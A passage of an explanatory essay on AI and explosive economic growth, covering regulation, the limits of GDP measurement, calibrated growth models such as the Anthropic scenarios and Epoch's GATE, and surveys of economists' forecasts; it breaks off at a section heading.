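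Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because a country that restricted AI could give up several times its present income and fall behind its rivals militarily. Limits on computing would also become harder to enforce as software improved. They cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a training run that now needs ten times the legal limit would need less than the limit within two and a half to four and a half years. They expect the control of AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the spread of weapons, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

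Their historical example is England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, when Parliament repealed the bans. In a recent parallel, Nolan reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American AI models by collecting billions of tokens of the models' output.

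The English case shows that a valuable technology is hard to keep from foreigners. It is weaker evidence about whether countries will restrict their own use of such a technology, since England used its machines freely. Politicians may also care less about the total gain than about who receives it. People who lose their jobs can vote against automation even if it makes the country richer. Clark answers that faster growth would bring in enough tax revenue to help them, but a government would have to promise this help convincingly before the growth arrived.

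The main proposals of 2026 would slow AI much less than a ban would. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If much stronger models would otherwise arrive once a year, the wait would stretch ten years of progress to between 11.6 and 12.5 years. That would hardly affect growth over the century, though it could determine whether a prediction about a particular year comes true. Delays would be much longer if a government often blocked training.

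Erdil and Besiroglu concede that regulation may delay AI's effects, but they ask whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. Moll and Imas look only 10 to 15 years ahead. A ten-year delay would therefore make Moll and Imas right without contradicting Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion.

### From one country to the world

Competition between countries weakens regulation because a single large country that allows rapid automation could raise world growth by itself. The United States produces about 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates. The table shows what world growth would be if the United States grew at each of the three rates while all other countries grew by 3 percent a year.

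| US growth per year | World growth in year 1 | World growth in year 6 | World growth in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| 100% | 28% | 91% | nearly 100% |

Growth of 10 percent in the United States would leave world growth far below 10 percent, because the country accounts for only about 15 percent of world GDP after adjustment for lower prices in poorer countries. Even US growth of 30 percent would at first raise world growth to only about 7 percent. World growth would then rise over time as the United States became a larger part of the total.

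Other countries would probably grow faster too, by buying cheap AI services and copying American methods. If the United States grew by 30 percent a year and other countries by 10 percent, as China did while catching up with richer countries, world growth would start at about 15 percent. But countries that banned the new methods would gain less, and the United States might run short of imported metals and machine parts if its suppliers could not keep up with demand.

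A small country would take much longer to affect the world average unless its growth was extreme. A country starting with 1 percent of world output would need about 70 years to produce half of it at 10 percent annual growth, 20 years at 30 percent and 7 years at 100 percent. The faster AI could make an economy grow, the less most governments could limit world growth by restricting AI while a few did not.

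## Whether measured GDP would show the growth

If an economy produced twice as much of most things, its measured real GDP would not necessarily grow by 100 percent. Real GDP combines millions of products that have no common unit, so the total depends on their prices, which AI would also change. Moll and Imas add that GDP may not fully capture what people gain from AI. Someone who forecasts 30 percent growth could therefore be right about the technology but wrong about measured GDP.

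### From spending to real output

Statisticians usually know how much people spend on a product and work out the quantity from that. *Estimating Methods*, a handbook from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, explains that they divide spending by a price index. If spending on bread rises by 10 percent and its price by 4 percent, real output of bread has grown by about 6 percent.

To combine products, BEA values both years' quantities at the first year's prices and again at the second year's. It then takes the geometric mean of the two results:

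growth factor = √[(Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀)]

Here p and q are prices and quantities, and 0 and 1 stand for the two years. Multiplying the yearly factors together gives a chained index. When changes are small, GDP growth is close to an average of all products' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending.

The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) illustrates the method with an economy that makes only computers and oranges. In a more extreme version, people start by spending $100 on each. The price of computers then halves every year for ten years, to about a thousandth of its original level, and people respond by buying 41 percent more computers each year. The price and number of oranges stay the same.

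In the first year, output grows by 21 percent at the old prices (from $200 to $241) and by 14 percent at the new ones (from $150 to $171), so real GDP grows by 17 percent. Growth then slows as computers take up a smaller share of people's spending.

| Year | Computers bought (start = 1) | Computers' share of spending | Real GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 41% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 26% | 11% |
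| 5 | 5.7 | 15% | 6% |
| 10 | 32 | 3% | 1% |

After ten years, people buy 32 times as many computers, but real GDP has not quite doubled, growing 7 percent a year. Until 1996, BEA valued output at the prices of a single base year. With the start of the decade as the base year, that method would give growth of 32 percent a year, because it values the thirtieth computer as highly as the first.

The chained figure better measures what the extra computers are worth to people. It also depends on how people respond to lower prices. If they had kept spending half their money on computers, they would have bought twice as many each year as the year before, and real GDP would have grown by 41 percent a year.

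### Better products

A price index should compare products of the same quality. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives the example of computers, whose official US price index fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. Buyers got a much better machine for their money, though they did not pay three quarters less.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tracked the lowest price at which customers could buy a given level of AI ability. The price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, or 94 percent after allowing for longer answers. Statistical agencies rarely record price falls of even 20 to 30 percent a year. US spending on AI computing grew by about 144 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, but Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,200 percent a year.

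Statistical agencies could not easily make such an adjustment now. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out that the US accounts have separate categories for three kinds of circular saw blade but none solely for AI, and no price data specific to AI. They say the choice of price index could substantially affect measured growth, especially for chips and servers.

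The effect on total GDP has probably been small so far. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed directly into final products. They present this as an upper bound. A higher benchmark score may be worth little to a customer, and firms buy much of the AI to make something else. When a law firm uses AI to draft contracts, GDP counts the contracts but doesn't count the AI separately. If statisticians measure the price and quality of the contracts correctly, an error in the price of AI changes how GDP is divided among industries but not the total.

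### New products

A new product has no earlier price to compare with its current one. In principle, statisticians could use the price at which nobody would have bought it. They usually add the product to the index only after it is on sale, however, and so miss the initial gain. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that leaving out mobile phones made the US price index for telecommunications rise 2.3 percentage points a year too fast.

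Better surveys could correct that error, but they could not solve a problem that Trammell (2026) describes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. Suppose an economy makes only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music too. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a larger share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall below what it would have been if nobody had invented them, although people would have the same amount of food.

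This happens because richer people want a different mix of products. If everyone divided their spending the same way at given prices no matter how rich they were, real consumption would depend only on what people consumed, not on the order in which products arrived.

Trammell suggests that inventing more products might slow measured growth, because researchers would have to divide their effort among more of them and because production of something still at the prototype stage may be hard to expand. In his most extreme model, every product eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet GDP growth never speeds up because people spend their money on newer products that are still scarce. He compares this to the way readers pay for new novels even though anyone can have unlimited digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales*.

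The model shows that growth need not accelerate, but it doesn't show that growth would stay low. Its constant growth rate depends on how quickly products go from scarce to free. If general-purpose robots could expand production of each new product within months, GDP could grow steadily at a very high rate.

### Free services and work at home

Many people pay nothing for AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates its value to US users by asking whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026, the average user would have wanted about $124 a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Consumers worldwide paid AI companies only about $14 billion in 2025.

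The average depends heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. Half of users said they would accept about $11 to give up AI, while 12 percent refused even $500. Nobody actually had to give it up, so the answers may differ from what people would do for real money, but the $500 cap makes the total too low.

By July 2026 the estimate had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The increase since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly. Over the full year the total rose by $67 billion, about 0.2 percent of US GDP, so counting this increase would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points. The uncounted benefit would have to rise more than thirty times as fast to hide the difference between 3 and 10 percent growth.

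AI can also move work out of the market. If someone prepares a tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant, GDP falls even though the return still gets done. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assigns no value to AI's use at home in its growth scenarios, because GDP excludes most of it.

Household robots could make this gap much larger. Suppose a family buys a robot for $30,000, Binder's estimate of what one costs to make, and it cooks and cleans 40 hours a week. At $30 an hour, that work is worth $62,400 a year, but GDP includes only the $30,000 purchase, in the year the family buys the robot. If the family also stops going to restaurants, GDP may fall in later years.

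### Machines that build machines

GDP counts a robot as investment even if it only builds more robots. If a company builds robots for its own use, statisticians have no sale price and must estimate the robots' value, often from costs. These estimates might miss some of the improvement in the robots.

Even so, a boom in machine-building would show clearly in measured GDP. Suppose machines account for half of all spending and the number produced doubles every year, while consumption grows by 3 percent a year. If machine prices halve each year, so that spending stays evenly divided, real GDP grows by about 44 percent a year.

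Trammell thinks self-replicating robots are a strong argument for explosive GDP growth. He notes that some octopuses reproduce 250,000-fold in a year and treats that as a lower bound on how fast machines could eventually multiply. The comparison is weak evidence about the coming decades, because an octopus doesn't have to build the mines and power stations that its offspring need. Binder's estimate that a supply chain could double in 9 to 14 months is a better guide.

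Trammell is also unsure that GDP would show the boom. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human attention, will permanently keep growth from exceeding ten times its present rate. Allowing for new products as well, he puts the chance that GDP growth never exceeds that level at about one half.

### Output, GDP and welfare

People who predict fast growth may mean that the economy will produce more things, that official GDP will rise, or that people will be better off. These often happen together, but AI could cause one without the others.

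| Case | Physical output | Measured GDP | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap cure replaces years of treatment | Fewer treatments | Falls at first | Rises |
| Robots mostly build more robots | Rises fast | Rises fast | Hardly changes until people consume more |
| A free AI tutor replaces a paid one | More lessons | Falls | Rises |
| People repair the damage from a disaster | More construction | Can rise | Lower than without the disaster |

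If pills costing $1 billion ended a disease whose treatment costs $100 billion a year, measured medical output would fall because doctors would carry out fewer treatments. GDP would recover as the doctors moved to other work, and rise further if patients returned to their jobs. But GDP would not count the main benefit, which is the extra years of healthy life.

In the robot economy, by contrast, GDP could grow by 44 percent while people ate and travelled little more than the year before. They would benefit later if the owners of the machines switched to making things people wanted.

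### What the definition of explosive growth settles

Erdil and Besiroglu apply their 30 percent threshold for explosive growth to output as statistical agencies would measure it under conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies. The agencies must include new product varieties and measure output often enough.

This makes the prediction a claim about GDP rather than welfare. Nobody could confirm it by counting robots at their 2025 prices or adding the value of free chatbots, or refute it with figures that left out new products or had not been updated for years.

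Measured growth can depend heavily on how often the figures are chained. In the economy of computers and oranges, annual chaining gives growth of 7 percent a year, while applying the same formula only once, to the first and last years, gives 15 percent. If AI changed prices as much in one year as they used to change in ten, annual figures could be as misleading as that single comparison, and statisticians would need to chain quarterly or monthly figures.

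The definition does not specify how to adjust for quality, so two agencies could follow today's standards and still disagree about how much better this year's AI is than last year's. Better data might arrive too late to settle a dispute about a particular year. Highfill and colleagues expect that changing government surveys to identify AI production would take many years.

### Which errors could hide 10 percent growth

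Research on earlier technologies suggests that measurement errors are usually modest. Korinek and McKelvey accept the finding that the internet's unmeasured benefits were too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. But they argue that AI could be different because it might replace workers. Earlier technologies helped workers, so their benefits were limited by what people had time to do with them.

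Free services and housework could hide a year or two of 10 percent growth, but hardly a decade of it. If output grew by 10 percent a year for ten years while official figures showed 3 percent, almost half of the final year's output would have to be missing from GDP. The missing share would be 90 percent if true growth were 30 percent a year, and 99.9 percent if it were 100 percent.

Poor adjustment for changes in quality is a more serious problem. The table shows how much prices would have to fall each year without statisticians detecting it for measured growth to stay at 3 percent.

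| True growth | If they mismeasure 5% of final spending | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 28% | 12% |
| 30% | 99% | 69% | 37% |
| 100% | over 99.99% | 96% | 73% |

The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen by 94 percent a year, so statisticians could conceivably miss a fall of 73 percent. If households spent 5 percent of their money on AI services, and valued the improvements as much as benchmark scores imply, growth of 10 percent could be missing from official figures. Growth of 30 or 100 percent could not plausibly be missed in this way, because errors that large would have to extend to products such as robots, cars and electricity, which statisticians can count directly.

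Korinek and McKelvey also expect the price of AI to fall more slowly, or even rise, once AI competes mainly with human workers instead of older AI. More of AI's growth would then appear in GDP, perhaps abruptly.

Baumol's cost disease could also keep measured growth below 10 percent, even without measurement error. In the economy of computers and oranges, perfect statistics would have shown about the same 7 percent a year.

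## What calibrated models must assume to reach 10 percent or more

Economists have built models that combine several of these mechanisms and calibrated them, choosing inputs to match real data wherever data exist. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The forecasts differ partly because some cover the United States and others the whole world, but mostly because of different assumptions about how much work AI takes over, how quickly, and how many machines people build to do it.

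*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates from 2023 to 2025, and only two of them have AI adding more than 3 percentage points to annual growth. Both come from models in which machines eventually take over most or all human work.

### Tasks affected times cost saving

Many of the lower estimates use a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024:

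TFP gain = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI could do × share of those worth automating × cost saving

The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving on a task raises economy-wide productivity by that saving multiplied by the task's share of spending.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs.

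| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| Tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The gap arises because Aghion and Bunel chose values two to three times as high as Acemoglu's for both task shares and one and a half times as high for the saving, and these differences multiply. Acemoglu thinks even his own result is probably too high, because the early studies of AI's benefits covered tasks that are easy to learn. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. A boom like the one electricity brought to Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, and one like the US computer boom of the 1990s would add 0.8.

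Neither set of inputs produces close to 10 percent growth. That would require TFP to grow by about 5 percent a year, roughly 4 points more than the United States has averaged, and the extra growth would add up to about 40 percent over ten years. With Aghion and Bunel's cost saving, TFP would rise by only 23 percent even if AI did every task. To reach 40 percent, AI would have to do every task at about 30 percent of today's cost. This estimate is rough because Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable for large changes.

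### The Anthropic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues add machines, job changes and research to this arithmetic. Their paper, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, covers the US economy until the start of 2030. They divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers, and all others. In their model, AI affects only cognitive work. Each time a worker performs a task, such as reviewing one contract, AI can either help or replace them. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and people who lose cognitive jobs need time to find other work.

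The three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
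| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

The growth rates are logarithmic, so 15.4 percent is 16.6 percent in ordinary terms.

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work, the same share that Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply (60 percent times 50 percent). TFP rises by 13.4 percent in the extreme scenario, only about twice Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent. But Aghion and Bunel spread their gain over ten years, while most of the gain in the extreme scenario comes after 2027. On the curves that Korinek and colleagues use, AI's share of all work rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 17 percent at the start of 2029 and 30 percent a year later. The 15 percent growth rate therefore mostly reflects a one-time increase in the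 level of output that happens very fast.

As in Jones's model of research, how much work AI takes over matters more than how well AI does it. In the paper's equations for an economy where workers change jobs immediately, the extreme inputs raise GDP by 43 percent. Halving the share of work that AI does cuts the increase to 19 percent. Lowering the productivity gain from 123 to 35 percent cuts it only to 31 percent, because the workers AI replaces still move to other tasks and new machines still do their old ones.

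The supply of those machines is the weakest part of the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues do not model saving, but assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what owners can charge for the use of capital. By 2030 the stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Since capital starts at 3.5 years of output, the United States would need extra capital worth almost two years of its GDP, or about $66 trillion. That is roughly what the whole world invests in two years. Falling chip prices would lower the cost, and foreigners could pay part of it, but it is hard to see how anyone could build so much by 2030. If capital responded only a third as strongly, GDP would rise by 21 percent instead of 32 percent.

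Slow job changes matter less. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, partly because wages in cognitive jobs take time to fall. If those wages adjusted immediately, unemployment would be 3.1 percent and GDP would be 37 percent higher than without AI.

Three omissions affect how to interpret the 15 percent.

- **Robotics.** AI does no physical work, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. If the same curves continued and workers changed jobs at once, growth would peak at between 20 and 25 percent in 2030 and fall below 10 percent by the mid-2030s, as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over.
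- **Demand.** Lost jobs cannot cause a slump in spending, so the model excludes the kind of downturn that Imas describes.
- **Feedback from research to automation.** A richer economy spends more on research, but the resulting ideas do not help AI take over more tasks. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI.

Korinek and colleagues build any self-improvement by AI into the inputs they choose, so their model does not derive it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version of the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption by firms. Some economists who reviewed the paper thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

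Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They then ran this model on the answers of the 3,259 who answered every question. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, and a quarter of these respondents' answers implied about 10 percent or more. Few respondents are likely to have worked out what their answers meant for GDP, so the results are better evidence of how sensitive the model is than of how fast the economy will grow.

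### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, describes a model of the world economy that derives automation from investment in computing. The model is a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research that makes hardware and software more efficient.
2. Larger training runs increase the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. The remaining computing capacity runs "digital workers", measured by how many people they could replace.
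4. Digital workers raise output, which pays for more investment.

The model assumes that a planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. It also assumes that human workers move freely to tasks that AI cannot do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks AI cannot do still limit output.

With the default inputs, growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and exceeds 30 percent once it can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. Epoch AI was surprised that growth sped up so early. A calculation with the model's production function shows why it can. If digital workers became unlimited in 30 percent of tasks and people moved to the rest, effective labour (the combined work of people and AI) would be two and a half times as large. With enough other capital, output could grow by the same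 factor. Spread over five years, that is growth of about 20 percent a year, but over 30 years it would add only about 3 percent a year.

The fast growth comes from investment. In the default run, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output, compared with the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies invested. This spending makes sense in the model because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could replace them would be worth a large part of that every year. The default run predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely.

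To make the results more realistic, Epoch AI added three frictions. AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks never move to other ones. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. It still exceeds 30 percent around the time AI can do all tasks.

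The frictions do not explain why the model's planner invests more in AI than the world does. With the first two in place, the planner still spends 15 percent of world output on AI in the first year. Epoch AI takes this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepts that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the model leaves out robotics and the slow spread of technology through firms, either of which would make early investment less profitable. It also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which would raise growth. In a remark quoted by Cunningham, Ege Erdil, one of the model's creators, says he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

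### Why similar automation shares give different growth

Growth is much faster in Epoch AI's model than in Anthropic's when both use the same definition of automation. Epoch AI counts a task as automated once AI is able to do it, even if nobody uses AI for it. At 30 percent automation, growth in its default run is a little over 20 percent. The comparable Anthropic scenario is the substantial one, in which AI can affect 30 percent of tasks and growth is only 5.4 percent. Growth reaches about 15 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but the 30 percent there is the share of work that AI does.

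Adoption explains much of the difference. In the substantial scenario, AI could help with 30 percent of all work, but people use it for only 40 percent of that, or 12 percent of all work. With Epoch AI's elasticity, unlimited digital workers would raise effective labour by at most 38 percent if they worked in 12 percent of tasks, and by at most 147 percent if they worked in 30 percent.

The amount of AI labour explains most of the remaining difference. Epoch AI's planner can keep adding digital workers to an automated task until more would add little output. In the substantial scenario, AI makes each affected piece of work only 57 percent more productive, and people still do a quarter of that work. GDP therefore rises by 8 percent instead of approaching the 38 percent limit.

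The models' different elasticities matter much less than their assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how much computing capacity they buy. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.6, unlimited digital workers in 30 percent of tasks would double effective labour instead of multiplying it by two and a half. Data on adoption and computing purchases are therefore the first things to check when judging which model is closer to the truth.

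### Full automation in 20 years or 5

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, computing gets cheaper over time, so machines can do tasks that need exponentially more of it. Economic growth then depends on how many tasks need very large amounts of computing.

According to the summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), if there is always a long tail of harder tasks, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining work each year and annual output growth is about 2 percent. If human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually pass it and can do every task. Korinek and Suh set the limit so that this happens after 20 years in one scenario and after 5 in another, the two ends of a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

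According to Cunningham, growth rises to about 18 percent a year in the 20-year scenario. In the 5-year scenario it reaches 19 percent, which doubles output every four years. Faster automation therefore makes rapid growth start sooner but barely raises the rate, since growth after full automation depends on saving and replication time.

At the world's present saving rate, growth of 18 percent would require a replication time of about 15 months. If full automation reduced replication time only to three years, people would have to save 65 percent of output to reach the same growth rate. Korinek and Suh's result therefore depends on full automation and on either productive machines or very high saving.

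Adding a fixed input such as minerals to the model eventually stops growth, while letting machines do research can make it keep accelerating.

### AI as a tool and as an agent

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, compares two versions of an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps human researchers. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace any worker or researcher and help create more agents. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random.

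Growth averages 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, where the median is 4.6 percent. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Growth is far higher in a few runs, but in 2 percent of runs Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World.

Median growth stays below 5 percent even when machines can do every job, because Agent World often has too few agents. Sytsma assumes that the economy spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on computing, and that one unit of hardware does the work of between 0.00001 and 0.01 full-time workers. That thousandfold range affects the difference in growth more than any other input, and Sytsma classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence. Sytsma also assumes the price of computing falls by 15 percent a year, which makes computing 26 times cheaper by 2045.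 If the price halved every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu report, computing would be 256 times cheaper by then.

Agents speed up growth most when they do nearly all the research. In runs where they make up at least 90 percent of researchers, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. The difference is small when they make up less than a quarter. Because the acceleration comes late, an economy could average 5 percent annual growth over 20 years and still be growing by more than 20 percent a year at the end.

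### The models compared

| Model | Region | Horizon | Share automated | Elasticity between tasks | Capital and research | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 10 years | 5% | Not used | Neither | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | Mainly US | 10 years | 30% | Not used | Neither | 0.68 points of extra TFP growth |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | US | To 2030 | 30% done with AI, 50% possible | 0.5 | Capital responds to its return; research hardly matters | 15% |
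| *GATE*, default | World | Several decades | 50–70% possible | 0.6 | Planner invests heavily in chips and AI research | Above 30% |
| *GATE*, three frictions | World | Several decades | 40% possible | 0.6 | Same, with weaker incentives | 12%, later above 30% |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline | Advanced economies | 20 years to full automation | 100% | Below 1 | Households save; no automated research | About 18% |
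| Sytsma, Agent World | Advanced economies | 2025–2045 | Up to 100% | Agents replace workers perfectly | Fixed saving rates; agents do research | 4.6% median, 5.8% mean |

Several models reach 10 percent growth without full automation if AI takes over about a third of all work within a few years. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation also passes 10 percent if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth of 30 percent requires both AI that can do most tasks and investment far beyond any yet seen. None of the models in the table gives 100 percent growth as a typical result. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues passes that rate, but only because research in chips and software keeps accelerating itself.

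### Extrapolating from today's economy

Calibration works best for inputs that economists can already measure, such as labour's share of income or how fast machines wear out, but the inputs that produce rapid growth mostly describe AI systems and factories that do not exist yet. Before mid-2026, GDP in the three Anthropic scenarios differs by only a few tenths of a percent, so past GDP data fit the scenario with 2.4 percent growth in 2030 about as well as the one with 15.4 percent.

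The elasticity between tasks has the same problem, because it matters little until machines do most of the work. Suppose digital workers became unlimited in a tenth of all tasks and people moved to the rest. Effective labour would rise by 31 percent with Epoch AI's elasticity and by 16 percent with the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. If that difference built up over a decade, measurement errors could easily hide it. If machines took over 90 percent of tasks, effective labour would be 345 times as large with Epoch AI's elasticity and 27 times as large with 0.3.

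On the curves that Korinek and colleagues use, AI would do about 2 percent of all work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. Surveys that measured how much work people do with AI, rather than how many firms use it, could distinguish these scenarios well before GDP data could.

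## Forecasts, bets, market prices and current growth figures

The 14 forecasts that Cunningham collected range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. The median is about 0.7 points, if forecasts given as ranges are counted at their midpoints. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 0.2 points for Europe, and Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points for US labour productivity. The highest forecast that does not assume almost complete automation is 2.8 points.

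Several of the low forecasts share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. An error in a shared input would carry over to every forecast that uses it. The IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both use Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks worth automating. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity assumption from Goldman Sachs and one other forecast on the list.

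### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it.

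Respondents first read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to choose each one as the best match that year. Under slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. Under rapid progress, it does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably. On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

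Respondents then forecast average annual growth in US real GDP over two five-year periods. The table shows the median answers, in percent.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
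| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

A minority expect much more growth than these medians. If AI progress is rapid, a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of at least 10 percent a year in the late 2040s, while a quarter of the economists expect at least 4.5 percent. Combining the economists' individual ranges gives about a 10 percent chance that growth exceeds 8.4 percent if progress is rapid. A few respondents worried about the opposite extreme, and one superforecaster entered −100 percent as the low end of the range because AI might cause human extinction.

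The two periods also make the survey a poor test of whether people expect a boom in the 2030s. The first period ends a year before the date of the survey's AI scenarios. If growth were 2.2 percent for four years and then 10 percent in 2029, the average would be 3.7 percent, the same as the AI experts' forecast if AI progress is rapid. The second period starts 15 years later, and one respondent pointed out that growth could be fastest while firms are adopting AI and have slowed again by then. Someone who expected growth of 15 percent a year from 2032 to 2042 could have answered 3 percent for both periods.

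In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists who expected modest growth mostly cited slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to a summary of the survey, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

Karger and colleagues find that economists' growth forecasts differ mostly because economists disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier conclusion that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

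A later survey by the same institute, in spring 2026, asked more generally about the world at the end of 2030. About 80 percent of each group thought it would look much like the world of 2026, according to *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026). *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks US GDP could reach $44 trillion by that year under "singularity-like conditions". From about $32 trillion now, that would be growth of about 8 percent a year, or less in real terms if the $44 trillion includes inflation.

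### The odds of explosive growth

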